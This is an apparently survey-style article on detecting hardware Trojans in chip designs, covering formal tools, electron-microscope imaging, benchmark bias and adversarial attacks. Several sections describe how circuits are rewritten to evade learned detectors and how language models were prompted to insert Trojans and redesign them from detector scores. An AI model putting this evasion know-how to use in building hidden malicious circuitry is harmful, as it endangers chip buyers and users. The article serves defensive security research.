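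Attackers can also exploit the fact that some formal tools follow a circuit one clock cycle at a time and stop at a limit. When Nahiyan and colleagues delayed a Trojan's activation by about a million cycles, a commercial formal tool that had caught the original version no longer found it. The change added 0.4% to the circuit's area. Their own method took about six minutes on either version, although its test generator can stop without an answer on very deep logic. A tool's limits therefore need adversarial testing even when the tool uses no machine learning.

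### Making rare conditions less rare

Test generation tries to activate a hidden Trojan rather than prove properties of the whole circuit. One early method, MERO, generates inputs until each rare net has taken its unusual value a chosen number of times. This is meant to make a trigger built from several of these nets more likely to fire. Four independent conditions that each hold for 1% of inputs coincide about once in 100 million inputs, but if the generated inputs raise each rate to 20%, they coincide about once in 625.

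A tester compares the chip's outputs with those of a Trojan-free chip. A wrong output is strong evidence that something is wrong with the chip, but a correct one shows only that the inputs used did not expose a Trojan. In other versions of the test, the tester looks for extra power consumption.

*ATTRITION* was designed to defeat test generation, so its criticism applies to this alternative at least as strongly as to learned detectors. The attack did poorly on one circuit in which many rare nets could take their unusual values at the same time. *ATTRITION* suggests that designers could restructure other circuits to have this property, but leaves the idea for future work.

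### Photographing the finished chip

None of the checks on design files can reveal changes a foundry made later. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to find such changes by comparing electron-microscope images of chips with their layouts. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the experiment, which used chips from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). The team couldn't alter the finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, changed the design files to create 40 mismatches. The researchers searching for the changes didn't know what or where they were.

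They found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, or one in 3,000. An engineer would inspect about 15 flagged cells for every real change found, which is manageable. All three missed changes were on the 28 nm chip.

The overall score does not show how much harder that chip was. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* separates out the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another and tests a newer method on the same images.

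| Chip generation | Cells replaced | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by newer method | False alarms with newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The newer method compares the positions of vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. It found every replacement, but on the 65 nm chip it mistook many bright imaging flaws for vias. Neither method learns from labelled examples of Trojans.

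The 2026 researchers looked for replacements that would be especially hard to see, which the 2023 team had not done. They found functionally different cells with identical via patterns in three of the four cell libraries, including five pairs at 28 nm. Most were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. A better algorithm can't separate two cells that look the same in the image. More specialised imaging might, but it would be costly to apply to a whole chip.

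To show the consequences, they designed a 28 nm processor in which two such replacements made it treat all software as fully privileged. They never manufactured it, and ordinary use would soon have exposed the change because it had no trigger. As a defence, they propose that designers avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, so that any replacement would look different from the cell that should be there. This added 0.013% to the area of the 28 nm design and 0.022% to its power consumption.

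Imaging has practical limits even when the cells look different. It happens after fabrication and destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. A Trojan in the masks will appear in every chip made from them, so one sample can reveal it, but an attacker who alters only some chips may escape detection. The inspector also needs a trusted layout to compare with the chip. If an IP vendor put the Trojan in the design, the chip will match its layout.

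Designers can also try to leave no room in a layout for a foundry attacker to add circuitry. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest in which four teams totalling 23 designers strengthened 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Where the disagreement lies

The value of these alternatives depends on who does the checking. A design house that distrusts its foundry has its own netlist and layout, so it can use equivalence checking, generated tests and imaging. The buyer of an IP core can use only information-flow verification, self-comparison for suitable designs, and learned detectors. If that buyer rejects learned detectors, parts of the design may go unchecked.

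How much weight the buyer should give a detector's verdict depends on five questions:

- How well does the detector work on new designs? If it mainly recognises circuits like those in its training data, a "clean" verdict on an unfamiliar design means little, even when nobody has tried to evade it.
- How much does evasion cost? Screening is more useful if an attacker must accept a larger or weaker Trojan than if a few hours of automated rewriting are enough.
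- Can the buyer trust the training data and the model? Ordinary test scores would not reveal a backdoor.
- Does hardening last? Training on evasive circuits may prepare a detector for new attacks, or only for the ones its developers already know.
- How far does a guarantee reach? A proof about a few changed gates doesn't cover a complete rewrite, just as a formal check designed for encryption cores doesn't cover a processor.

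## Do test scores carry over to unfamiliar designs?

A detector's test score gives a buyer little evidence of how well the detector will work on a new design if the test circuits closely resemble the training circuits. They often do, because researchers train and test on a small public collection in which many files are versions of the same circuit.

### A small and unusual set of examples

According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024), a learned detector's accuracy depends solely on its training data, which usually comes from Trust-Hub. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) say they built a benchmark suite because researchers had no standard circuits for comparing detection techniques. Circuits that are good for comparing detectors may not resemble the designs a company buys.

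Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, counts 106 benchmarks in the TrustHUB collection. Half of them use one of two host circuits, an AES encryption core (28) or an RS232 serial port (25). The Trojans may also lack variety. Krieg notes that nobody has reported a real hardware Trojan attack, so benchmark makers have to guess what one would look like. Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing GHOST*, argue that people who insert Trojans by hand bring their own habits and assumptions, which makes the Trojans predictable.

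Krieg examined 83 of the benchmarks and judged only three to be effective Trojans. To count as effective, a Trojan had to work as documented, do harm that an attacker could trigger deliberately, stay hidden from the engineer who integrates the core, and survive synthesis from RTL into gates. One AES benchmark is supposed to leak the key after a particular sequence of inputs. In simulation, the trigger switched on only after that sequence, but after synthesis it switched on as soon as the circuit came out of reset. The attack also required the buyer to connect ports that the original core did not have.

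This standard is strict, since one failure out of four is enough to reject a benchmark. A detector that analyses a circuit's structure also doesn't need the trigger to fire. The faults still matter, though, if a detector learns to recognise them. Many of the netlist benchmarks contain a trigger gate with both inputs wired to the same signal, a mistake that a competent attacker would avoid. Many also have triggers in such inactive parts of the circuit that Krieg, using a SAT solver, could almost never find inputs that activate them. A real attacker needs a trigger that works and might have to put it somewhere else.

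The proportions of clean and malicious examples cause a separate bias. Because Trojan gates are scarce within a netlist, developers usually give each one more weight so that clean gates don't dominate training. If there are 143 clean gates for each Trojan gate, balancing the two classes makes one Trojan gate count as much as 143 clean ones, so a few unusual Trojan gates can strongly affect what the model learns.

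Collections of whole designs, such as GNN4TJ's, tend to have the opposite imbalance, with mostly infected designs. Training on such a collection only slightly penalizes a model for labeling every design infected.

### The same netlists split in three ways

Xiao and colleagues measured how much testing on familiar circuits raises a detector's score. Their 16 Trust-Hub netlists belong to five host families: the RS232 serial port and four standard test circuits from the ISCAS-89 collection.

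| Host family | Netlists | Gates | Trojan gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS232 | 7 | 1,505 | 89 |
| s15850 | 1 | 2,182 | 26 |
| s35932 | 3 | 16,341 | 62 |
| s38417 | 3 | 16,058 | 71 |
| s38584 | 2 | 13,038 | 92 |
| Total | 16 | 49,124 | 340 |

They trained three kinds of model: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features; a random forest; and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The features, settings and threshold stayed the same throughout, and only the division into training and test data changed:

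- In the pooled split, the software mixes all 49,124 gates and deals them into ten groups. It tests each group with a model trained on the other nine.
- With one circuit held out, it tests each netlist with a model trained on the other 15, which can include the same host with a different Trojan.
- With one family held out, it tests each family with a model that has seen no version of that host.

| Model | Measure | Pooled split | One circuit held out | One family held out |
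|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | F1 | 0.914 | 0.636 | 0.460 |
| Random forest | Average precision | 0.978 | 0.851 | 0.577 |
| XGBoost | F1 | 0.946 | 0.732 | 0.464 |
| XGBoost | Average precision | 0.976 | 0.817 | 0.544 |
| Logistic regression | F1 | 0.286 | 0.227 | 0.246 |
| Logistic regression | Average precision | 0.778 | 0.663 | 0.609 |

Each score is an average over the five families, so the small RS232 family counts as much as families ten times its size. The two tree-based models differed by only 0.03 in F1 on the pooled gates, but the F1 of both fell by more than 0.45 when the test family was missing from the training data. Average precision also fell, which means many Trojan gates had dropped below clean gates in the ranking, and changing the threshold could not correct that order.

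On a chip with a million gates, 100 of them malicious, XGBoost would catch 94 of the malicious gates and wrongly flag about 1,100 others at its pooled-split rates. At its rates on unseen families, it would catch 55 and wrongly flag about 7,400.

Near-duplicate files probably explain much of the gap. In the four families with more than one netlist, 46,626 of the 46,628 clean gates share a name with a gate in another netlist of the same family. The models don't take names as input, but the matches show that the files contain almost the same host circuit. In the pooled split, a clean gate's match in another file has a 90% chance of being in the training data. If the gate has matches in two other files, the chance that at least one of them is in the training data is 99%.

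The twin usually has similar features and is labelled "clean", so a model can do well by recognising the host's own gates and flagging whatever is left over. An engineer would do much the same with a golden model, but the buyer of an unfamiliar core has no such reference.

For each Trojan gate tested, the pooled split also puts about nine-tenths of that Trojan's other gates in the training data. Holding out the whole netlist removes those gates but usually leaves the host's logic in other files, and the random forest's F1 drops to 0.636. Holding out the whole family removes the host's logic as well, and F1 drops to 0.460. The two tests are identical for s15850, which has only one netlist, so the drop from 0.636 to 0.460 comes entirely from the other four families, whose F1 falls by 0.22 on average.

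Xiao and colleagues checked whether something else could explain the gap between the pooled split and the family holdout. They changed the random seeds, removed groups of features and left out three netlists that had needed repairs or assumptions. The gap remained in every check for both tree-based models, but its size varied. Without the three netlists, the random forest's F1 was 0.680 on the pooled split and 0.358 on the family holdout, a smaller gap than in the full data.

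One check suggests that extra features can lower scores on unfamiliar circuits. The random forest scored 0.544 on unseen families with only the 13 features that describe a gate's position and connections, compared with 0.460 with all 36. Using only the seven features that describe signal activity gave scores below 0.23, even in the pooled split. The unusually inactive triggers that Krieg criticises therefore probably did little to inflate the scores in this experiment.

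### How far the drop generalises

Five families are too few to show how large the drop would be on circuits in general. When tested on families they were not trained on, the models detected 92% to 100% of the Trojan gates in s15850 but only 11% to 20% in s38584. On RS232, logistic regression, the simplest model, detected 63%, compared with 29% for XGBoost and 7% for the random forest.

Both tree-based models scored lower on every family when it was held out. If rises and drops were equally likely, all five scores would drop one time in 32. A two-sided test also counts five rises, which doubles this to p = 0.0625. That is the smallest p-value the test can give with five families, so it could not have reached the usual 0.05 level however large the drops were. The five results are also not fully independent, because the models share much of their training data.

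The netlists also come from one cell library, and nobody changed the Trojans in response to the detector. A new library or an adaptive attacker could lower the scores further, but this experiment doesn't measure either effect.

In a separate experiment, Whitten and colleagues also found that detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar circuit families. They described each gate in 30 Trust-Hub circuits with five features and held out one circuit at a time for testing. XGBoost's F1 was 0.80 across the RS232 netlists but 0.06 across the ISCAS ones. When they held out whole families, F1 was 0.033 for XGBoost and 0.003 for a random forest.

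Whitten and colleagues take the RS232 result to confirm that the features capture genuine signs of Trojans within one kind of circuit, but the result could also come from overlap between the training and test data. The 22 RS232 netlists contain only 11 Trojan designs, each in two versions for different manufacturing technologies. When the software tested one version, the other was in the training data, usually with the same Trojan.

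However, the detector sometimes missed Trojans even in a familiar circuit. It was tested on each of the three s35932 netlists after training on the other two, and it caught only two of their 59 Trojan gates in total. Whitten and colleagues attribute the misses to the detector's features, whose values depend heavily on a circuit's overall size and connections.

Richer features may transfer better. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) combines a graph neural network with a later step that uses explanation techniques to correct the network's predictions. Whitten and colleagues report that this detector caught 98.47% of Trojan gates and passed 98.14% of clean ones with whole families held out. Its recall is far higher than the 55% XGBoost reached in the five-family experiment.

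But SALTY also wrongly flags 1.86% of clean gates, compared with XGBoost's 0.74%. On the 49,124 gates in that experiment, SALTY's rates would produce about 335 hits and 907 false flags, for an F1 of about 0.42. XGBoost's average rates would give almost the same F1. High recall on unfamiliar circuits seems possible, but at SALTY's false-flag rate, a clean chip with a million gates would produce 18,600 false flags.

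### A model that flagged every circuit

GNN4TJ's high published scores came from a test that held out whole hosts. But when Gohil and colleagues ran the trained model that the developers had released on 19 infected and 15 clean circuits, nearly all of them files from the same developers, it flagged all 34.

Its accuracy was therefore 19 out of 34, or 55.88%, which is the share of infected circuits in the test. If 30 of the 34 circuits had been infected, flagging all 34 would have scored 88%. A detector that flags every circuit has 100% recall but gives a buyer no information about any particular design.

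Unfamiliar designs can't be the main explanation for the retest results, because nine of the 15 clean circuits were in the model's training data. The released model may differ from the one behind the published scores. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *TrojanGYM* that the original GNN4TJ was trained on 23 public designs, whereas Yasaei and colleagues describe a collection of 132. If the released model had the smaller training set, the retest discredits that model but doesn't show that the published scores were wrong.

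The 2022 article by Yasaei and colleagues predates the retest, so it doesn't address it. But the developers' own netlist model had already behaved this way on one circuit when they removed its pooling step.

### Trojans that language models wrote

Faruque and colleagues saw the opposite failure with hw2vec, a toolkit from some of GNN4TJ's developers. To find out whether language models could produce Trojans that a learned detector would miss, they asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B to insert Trojans into a memory controller, a serial port and an AES core. For each design, every model attempted one Trojan that alters results, one that leaks data and one that disables the circuit.

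Of the 27 attempts, 14 produced a Trojan that compiled, did not disrupt normal operation, caused harm when triggered and survived synthesis. GPT-4 wrote eight of them, Gemini five and Llama one. The toolkit's pretrained model flagged none of the 14, which Faruque and colleagues report as 100% evasion.

That figure overstates the evidence. Five of the 14, all in the AES core, never received a verdict because the software reached its four-hour time limit. A buyer would probably investigate a core that the tool couldn't process rather than accept it. That leaves nine missed Trojans in two fairly small designs. Faruque and colleagues also report no results for clean designs, and a model that called everything clean would have missed the same nine, so their test can't show whether the model could tell clean designs from infected ones.

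Some of the Trojans would be easy to notice in other ways. One made the memory controller 41% larger. Four depend on a dedicated external trigger signal, and at least one of these adds ports to the original core. Krieg treated extra ports as a flaw in many Trust-Hub benchmarks because an engineer integrating the core may notice them immediately.

Sreekumar and colleagues object that the detector had never been trained on Trojans like these, so it missed them mainly because they were unfamiliar, not because they were stealthy. They therefore retrained GNN4TJ. They had GPT-4 insert four types of Trojan into each of 884 clean designs, using the method of Faruque and colleagues, which gave 3,536 infected designs. They also replaced the software that turns code into graphs, and the timeouts disappeared.

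A single retrained model still caught none of the 14 Trojans. Its internal representations of infected and clean training designs overlapped noticeably. Sreekumar and colleagues then trained four models, one for each type of Trojan, and flagged a design if any of the four did. Together, the models caught seven of the 14 Trojans: five of the six that disable the circuit, but only two of the eight that alter results or leak data.

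The retraining supports the objection only in part. If unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, the single model should also have improved after training on thousands of similar examples, but it didn't. Some of the combined detector's improvement may also come from its rule, which flags a design if any of the four models does. If each model wrongly flagged 10% of clean designs, and their errors were independent, the combination would wrongly flag 34%. Sreekumar and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for the 14-Trojan test, so it is unclear how many false alarms came with the seven detections. This omission is serious because an earlier version of the detector flagged every clean circuit when another laboratory tested it.

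They also mention that the developers of SilentBite, a tool for writing Trojans, reported a substantially higher detection rate on Trojans from the same framework but did not explain how their detector differed. The disagreement is a reason to treat an escape as a result for one Trojan and one detector setup, not as evidence that the Trojan would evade learned detectors in general.

### Whether more data removes the bias

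Yasaei and colleagues started with 34 Trojans in three host circuits. To enlarge the collection, they copied some of these Trojans into two other encryption cores, DES and RC5, which added new circuits but no new Trojans. When they later held out every DES design for testing, the training data could still contain the same Trojans in their original hosts. The test therefore measured performance on unfamiliar circuits much more rigorously than performance on unfamiliar Trojans.

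Language models can write Trojans for hundreds of host circuits, which largely solves the shortage of circuits, but they don't necessarily produce new kinds of Trojan. Faruque and colleagues modelled their three types on Trust-Hub, so the generated examples keep categories that people chose. The 3,536 retraining examples also came from a single language model, GPT-4, and covered four types of Trojan. A detector trained on them could learn patterns specific to GPT-4's code along with the signs of a Trojan.

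The small retest shows no sign of that bias. The four-model detector caught four of the eight Trojans that GPT-4 wrote and three of the six that the other language models wrote. But with so few examples, even a fairly large difference could go unnoticed.

Editing style is another possible shortcut. GPT-4 had edited every infected design in the retraining data, while the clean designs came from an existing collection, so a detector could separate the two groups by learning which files GPT-4 had edited. One remedy would be to have GPT-4 make harmless changes to the clean designs, so that its style appears in both groups.

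A more demanding test would hold out the source of the Trojans as well as the host circuit. For example, developers could train a detector on Trojans from Trust-Hub and one language model, then test it on unfamiliar hosts containing Trojans written by human specialists or a different language model. The test would also need clean designs from the new sources, or a detector could score well by flagging anything unfamiliar.

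For existing benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues recommend publishing the pooled and family-held-out scores side by side, with a separate result for each family. The pooled score can be relevant to a company that checks new variants of a core already represented in the training data, but a company that buys a core from a new vendor should look at the family-held-out score. Both should set the threshold using designs built with their own cell libraries and synthesis tools, because they can't tell from Trust-Hub how many false alarms their reviewers will have to handle.

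## Can a malicious circuit be rewritten to pass a detector?

The missed Trojans described so far were unfamiliar to the detectors, but nobody had adjusted them to exploit a particular detector's weaknesses, as an adaptive attacker would. Published attacks on netlist and RTL detectors show that such adjustments work and usually take hours or days of computing. It is less clear how often a Trojan escapes completely, because several of these studies count a partial miss as a success.

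### Why circuits differ from images

An attacker can't disguise a circuit by adding faint noise, as they could with an image. *AttackGNN* gives the example of an adder with one extra wire. The wire makes two gates drive the same input, which breaks a design rule, and the circuit no longer adds correctly.

The attacker can't derive a circuit from the feature values that would fool the detector either. Nozawa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Hardware-Trojan Detection at Gate-Level Netlists* that the conversion from circuit to features can't be reversed. Attackers therefore have to search among circuits that still work.

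They have plenty to choose from, because every function has an unlimited number of circuits that compute it. A four-input AND gate outputs 1 only when all four inputs are 1. Three two-input AND gates do the same job if two of them feed the third. The output nets of the two versions compare as follows when flip-flops supply the four inputs:

| | One four-input gate | Three two-input gates |
|---|---|---|
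| Output when all inputs are 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output for the other 15 combinations | 0 | 0 |
| Gate inputs one level back | 4 | 2 |
| Gate inputs two levels back | 0 | 4 |
| Gates between the output and the nearest flip-flop | 1 | 2 |

The behaviour is identical, but the values in the last three rows differ, so a detector that uses only those rows treats the two versions as different nets. The attacker doesn't need to run a slow equivalence proof on the whole circuit, because each small replacement is already known to preserve the circuit's function.

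Hasegawa and colleagues found that successful rewrites mainly changed the trigger. Spreading its condition over more levels of gates changes the input counts that make the trigger stand out.

After every equivalent rewrite, the trigger still responds to the same inputs and the payload still does the same harm. A check that depends only on behaviour, such as Duque Antón and colleagues' comparison of a circuit with itself, should therefore reach the same answer, although the solver may take longer. Giving a learned detector data on signal activity is a weaker remedy, because the rewrite creates new nets inside the trigger, each with its own activity. Detectors that relied on activity alone also did poorly in tests by Xiao and colleagues, even without an attacker.

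### What the attacker may see and change

The published attacks differ widely in how much of the circuit they let the attacker change. *Adversarial Examples for Hardware-Trojan Detection at Gate-Level Netlists* (Nozawa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of replacing a finished Trojan's gates with equivalent ones. The 2021 journal article and Hasegawa and colleagues' 2022 work developed this idea. *AttackGNN* rebuilds the host circuit along with the Trojan. *NetDeTox* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) rewrites selected regions of a circuit.

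*ATTRITION* (Gohil and colleagues) lets the attacker choose which signals will trigger a new Trojan. *TrojanForge* (Sarihi, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) does the same with a different kind of feedback. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar and colleagues) gives the attacker the most freedom, since a language model can redesign the whole Trojan in RTL after receiving the detector's response.

| Attack | Tool under attack | Feedback to the attacker | Reported effort |
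|---|---|---|---|
| Nozawa and colleagues; Hasegawa and colleagues | Neural network that scores nets | A probability for each Trojan net | Five replaced gates in the 2022 tests |
| *ATTRITION*, Gohil and colleagues | Eight ways of generating chip tests | None from the defender | About 12 hours of training for a large design |
| *AttackGNN*, Gohil and colleagues | TrojanSAINT and three tools for other tasks | Scores or labels | Under 12 hours for all four tools |
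| *TrojanForge*, Sarihi and colleagues | Five sets of test inputs | Detected or not detected | 300,000 attempts per circuit, taking up to six days |
| *NetDeTox*, Wang and colleagues | Three tools for other tasks | Scores | 9 to 121 queries on average |
| *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar and colleagues | Retrained version of GNN4TJ | Scores from the models that raised the alarm | Up to four attempts per Trojan |

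Only three of these rows involve a learned Trojan detector. *ATTRITION* and *TrojanForge* attack test inputs, while *NetDeTox* attacks neural networks used for other hardware-security tasks.

### Replacing a few of the Trojan's gates

Nozawa and colleagues reported that equivalent replacements lowered the true positive rate of a neural network by up to 30.15 percentage points. To compare possible rewrites, they defined a "Trojan-net concealment degree":

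concealment degree = average of log(p) over all the Trojan's nets

Here *p* is the detector's probability that a net belongs to a Trojan. A lower concealment degree means a Trojan is better hidden on average, but the detector may still flag one of its nets. Suppose one Trojan has two nets with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and another has two nets at 0.3. Their concealment degrees are about −3.5 and −1.2, so the first Trojan is rated as better hidden. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the detector flags one net of the first Trojan and neither net of the second.

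Hasegawa and colleagues tested this measure and two others, one of which considers only the most suspicious net. For each of 14 Trust-Hub netlists, they trained a detector on the other 13 and then attacked it. Replacing five gates lowered the average true positive rate from 75.2% to between 42.2% and 50.2%, depending on the measure.

The fall in these rates exaggerates how much of the Trojan disappears from the reviewer's list, because replacing gates also adds Trojan nets. The published percentages imply that five replacements usually added about ten nets. In one RS232 netlist, the rate fell from 100% to 78.3%, which corresponds to the detector flagging 36 of 36 Trojan nets before the attack and 36 of 46 afterwards.

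Across all 14 netlists, the most effective attack cut the number of flagged Trojan nets by about a quarter, from 343 out of 410 to roughly 260 out of 550. No Trojan escaped detection entirely under any of the three measures, although in a few cases the detector flagged only one net out of more than 20.

One remaining flag may be enough to find a Trojan if there are few false alarms. On the s38417 netlists, the unattacked detector wrongly flagged fewer than ten of about 5,800 clean nets, so an engineer could check every flagged net and would probably find the Trojan. On one s35932 netlist, it wrongly flagged about 1,800 clean nets, or 29%. Among that many false alarms, both the original Trojan and a rewritten one with a handful of flags would be hard to find.

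Ikegami, Negishi and colleagues, in *Hardware Trojan Generation against ML-based Hardware Trojan Detection*, attacked a random forest detector by varying the Trojan's own parameters instead of replacing its gates. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. In their experiments, the resulting Trojans lowered the detection rate, so random forests share this weakness with neural networks.

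### Rebuilding the whole circuit

*AttackGNN* also uses reinforcement learning, but its program chooses which types of gate a synthesis tool may use instead of editing individual gates. The tool then rebuilds the circuit using only those types. The reward depends on how badly the target performs on the rebuilt circuit. Gohil and colleagues report success against TrojanSAINT on every infected Trust-Hub circuit they tried.

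"Success" has an unusual meaning here. TrojanSAINT's score is the mean of its true positive and true negative rates, and an attack succeeds if that mean falls below 50%. Very different outcomes can satisfy the rule, as these invented examples show:

| Detector's output on the rewritten circuit | True positive rate | True negative rate | Mean | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses every Trojan gate and flags 10% of clean gates | 0% | 90% | 45% | Yes |
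| Catches 70% of Trojan gates and flags 80% of clean gates | 70% | 20% | 45% | Yes |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% | No |

The last result, a completely clean report, doesn't count as a success, even though an attacker would want it most. The second result does count, although a buyer would see alarms all over the circuit and might well reject the core. A mean below 50% is worse than flagging gates at random, so the detector had become useless for finding the Trojan, but the figure doesn't show how often a buyer would have received a clean report.

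The attack on TrojanSAINT also needed very little searching, because the program rebuilt each circuit only once and chose from ten restrictions or the option of doing nothing. In a separate demonstration, Gohil and colleagues put a key-leaking Trojan in an AES core and obtained ten different circuits that scored 50% or lower. That matches the number of available restrictions, so apparently every one worked.

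That result suggests that TrojanSAINT is sensitive to resynthesis in general, not just to changes chosen to evade it. Engineers resynthesise circuits for ordinary reasons, and Nader Tehrani and colleagues note that commercial tools already blend a Trojan written in RTL into the surrounding gates. Gohil and colleagues don't give a score for the AES core before the rewrite, so part of the failure may come from the detector's unfamiliarity with that core. A better test would be to resynthesise the same infected circuits with a range of normal settings, which would show how much the attacker's choices add to the failure.

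The paper's summary table also lists a 100% success rate against GNN4TJ, but Gohil and colleagues did not test that detector adversarially. It already flagged every circuit, so they saw no point in attacking it.

Wang and colleagues show in *NetDeTox* that similar rewriting can be much more efficient. Reinforcement learning picks promising parts of the circuit, a language model plans how to rewrite them, and software checks that the function is unchanged. They targeted a piracy detector, which compares two circuits for signs of copying; a reverse-engineering tool; and a tool that recovers the secret key from a "locked" circuit.

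Using six language models, *NetDeTox* met its success criterion in 168 of 186 cases against the piracy detector, 141 of 144 against the reverse-engineering tool and 23 of 24 against the key-recovery tool. Wang and colleagues did not test it on a Trojan detector, so the results don't give an evasion rate for Trojans. They are still relevant because the reverse-engineering tool uses the same type of neural network as TrojanSAINT, but disguising a copied adder is a different task from disguising a trigger, which must keep testing for a rare condition however its gates are arranged.

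### Choosing a trigger that the tests will miss

*ATTRITION* places the attacker in a foundry, where they can reconstruct the netlist from the layout. The attacker knows what kind of tests the buyer will run but not the actual inputs. A reinforcement-learning program looks for sets of four signals that can all take their rare values at once but seldom do.

The program generated 100 Trojans for each of eight designs, ranging from about 1,800 to 193,000 gates. TARMAC, the best of the four methods that check a chip's outputs, missed 75.25% of these Trojans on average, compared with 14.37% of randomly placed ones. Combining all the output tests still left an average miss rate of 64.37%. On one processor, TARMAC missed 1% of the random Trojans and 87% of the program's.

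Gohil and colleagues report a 47-fold improvement over random Trojans. That figure averages the ratios for eight designs, and some of those ratios are huge because TARMAC missed almost no random Trojans. Dividing the average miss rates instead gives an improvement of about 5.2 times. Their 211-fold figure for side-channel tests is similarly skewed by a single AES design with a ratio of 1,668. On two processors, the chosen Trojans were easier to detect in side-channel tests than random ones.

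Much of the advantage didn't require reinforcement learning. A simpler program that picked triggers at random and discarded the easy ones achieved 49.62% against TARMAC.

*TrojanForge* can in principle use any detector that answers yes or no, including a learned one, but in the experiments the detectors were five sets of test inputs. Sarihi and colleagues trained the attack against one set and tried the resulting Trojans on the others. For Trojans trained against a set called DETERRENT, the success rate exceeded 60% on one circuit and 90% on another. On a third circuit, fewer than 30% of the Trojans escaped all the sets combined. The tool could not insert working Trojans in two of the eight circuits, because the candidate signals depended on many of the same inputs and couldn't take their rare values at the same time.

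The program made 300,000 attempts per circuit with yes-or-no feedback, choosing five trigger signals from a list of 20. Only 15,504 combinations are possible, so it made about 19 attempts for each one, although it also varied where the payload went. The experiment therefore doesn't show how few verdicts a better-organised attacker would need. It also simplified the feedback by working out beforehand which triggers the test inputs would activate, which a real attacker could do only with a copy of those inputs.

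Some Trojans stayed hidden even though the test inputs activated their triggers, because other logic blocked the altered signal before it reached an output. Counting activated triggers can therefore overstate how many Trojans a tester would notice.

### Letting a language model try again

*TrojanGYM* comes closest to simulating an attacker who redesigns a Trojan until it passes a detector. It prompted each of four language models to insert four types of Trojan into four designs: a memory, an AES core, a serial port and a RISC-V processor. The detector was the four-model version of GNN4TJ that Sreekumar and colleagues had retrained on Trojans written by GPT-4. If it caught a Trojan, the language model received the scores and tried again.

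They report that 36% of the 64 combinations evaded the detector. The strongest language model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.75%. They also describe the remaining 64% as the detection rate, but that figure includes designs that never compiled or failed ordinary functional tests. The results for the individual attempts give this breakdown:

| Language model | Evaded | Caught on every attempt | Caught, then stopped working | Never worked |
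|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 14 | 4 | 23 |

The detector had something to catch in only 41 of the 64 cases. The attack succeeded in 23 of those, or 56%. Also excluding the four designs that later stopped working raises the rate to 62%. Claude Opus 4.5 evaded the detector in 11 of its 12 working cases.

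Twelve of the 14 Trojans that the detector caught every time were in the RISC-V processor. The detector may recognise Trojans especially well in that design, or it may flag the processor whether or not it contains a Trojan. Sreekumar and colleagues don't report how it classifies the clean version, so these 12 detections may not show that it can tell an infected processor from a clean one. On the other three designs, evasion succeeded in 21 of the 27 working cases (78%).

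The evasion rate may also be too high. The functional tests checked that each altered design still did its normal job, but they did not activate the Trojan to see whether it caused harm. A language model rewriting a Trojan to make it less visible could produce one that does nothing. Faruque and colleagues did check for harm, and only about half of their attempts met all their requirements.

The value of the feedback is uncertain too. Eight Trojans passed on the first attempt, before the language models had seen any scores, and the other 15 passed later. Claude Opus 4.5 went from two successes on the first attempt to 11 by the fourth. Sreekumar and colleagues conclude that it used the detector's reports better than the other models did. They may well be right, but some Trojans would probably have passed on a later attempt even without feedback. A control group with the same number of attempts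 and no scores would separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of extra attempts.

Sreekumar and colleagues argue that the language model's ability limits this attack more than the surrounding software does. If so, the 36% average mostly reflects the weaker models they included, and a buyer should plan for an attacker who uses the strongest model available.

### Would a real supplier get this much feedback?

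Most attacks on learned detectors assume that the attacker can read the detector's scores. Hasegawa and colleagues defend this assumption by citing policies that require machine-learning systems to explain their decisions. To comply, a detection service might supply a probability for each net. The service could show these probabilities to the buyer but not the supplier. But Nozawa and colleagues note that the same company may sell one core and buy another, so a dishonest supplier might get the scores as a customer.

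Hiding the scores would make the search harder but would not stop it. In *TrojanGYM*, about one in five of the working designs passed on the first attempt, without any feedback. The attack on TrojanSAINT had only ten restrictions to try, so an attacker could submit all ten versions and keep any that the detector labeled clean.

A paid service could limit the number of submissions and look for near-identical circuits from the same customer. Wang and colleagues' comparison implies that *AttackGNN* needed about 2,500 queries. That many would stand out at a service like HTfinder, which carries out a few inspections a year. The 9 to 121 queries that *NetDeTox* needed might also attract attention there, though not at an automated service with thousands of users.

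These limits don't help if the attacker has a private copy of the detector. Gohil and colleagues downloaded TrojanSAINT's code and a trained GNN4TJ model from public repositories, so an attacker could query either one without the buyer knowing. If the buyer's model is secret, the attacker could train a substitute on Trust-Hub and hope the same rewrite fools both. *TrojanForge* examined this kind of transfer between sets of test inputs. The attacks on TrojanSAINT and the retrained GNN4TJ were scored on the same models that had guided them, so they don't show how well a rewrite would fool a detector the attacker has never queried.

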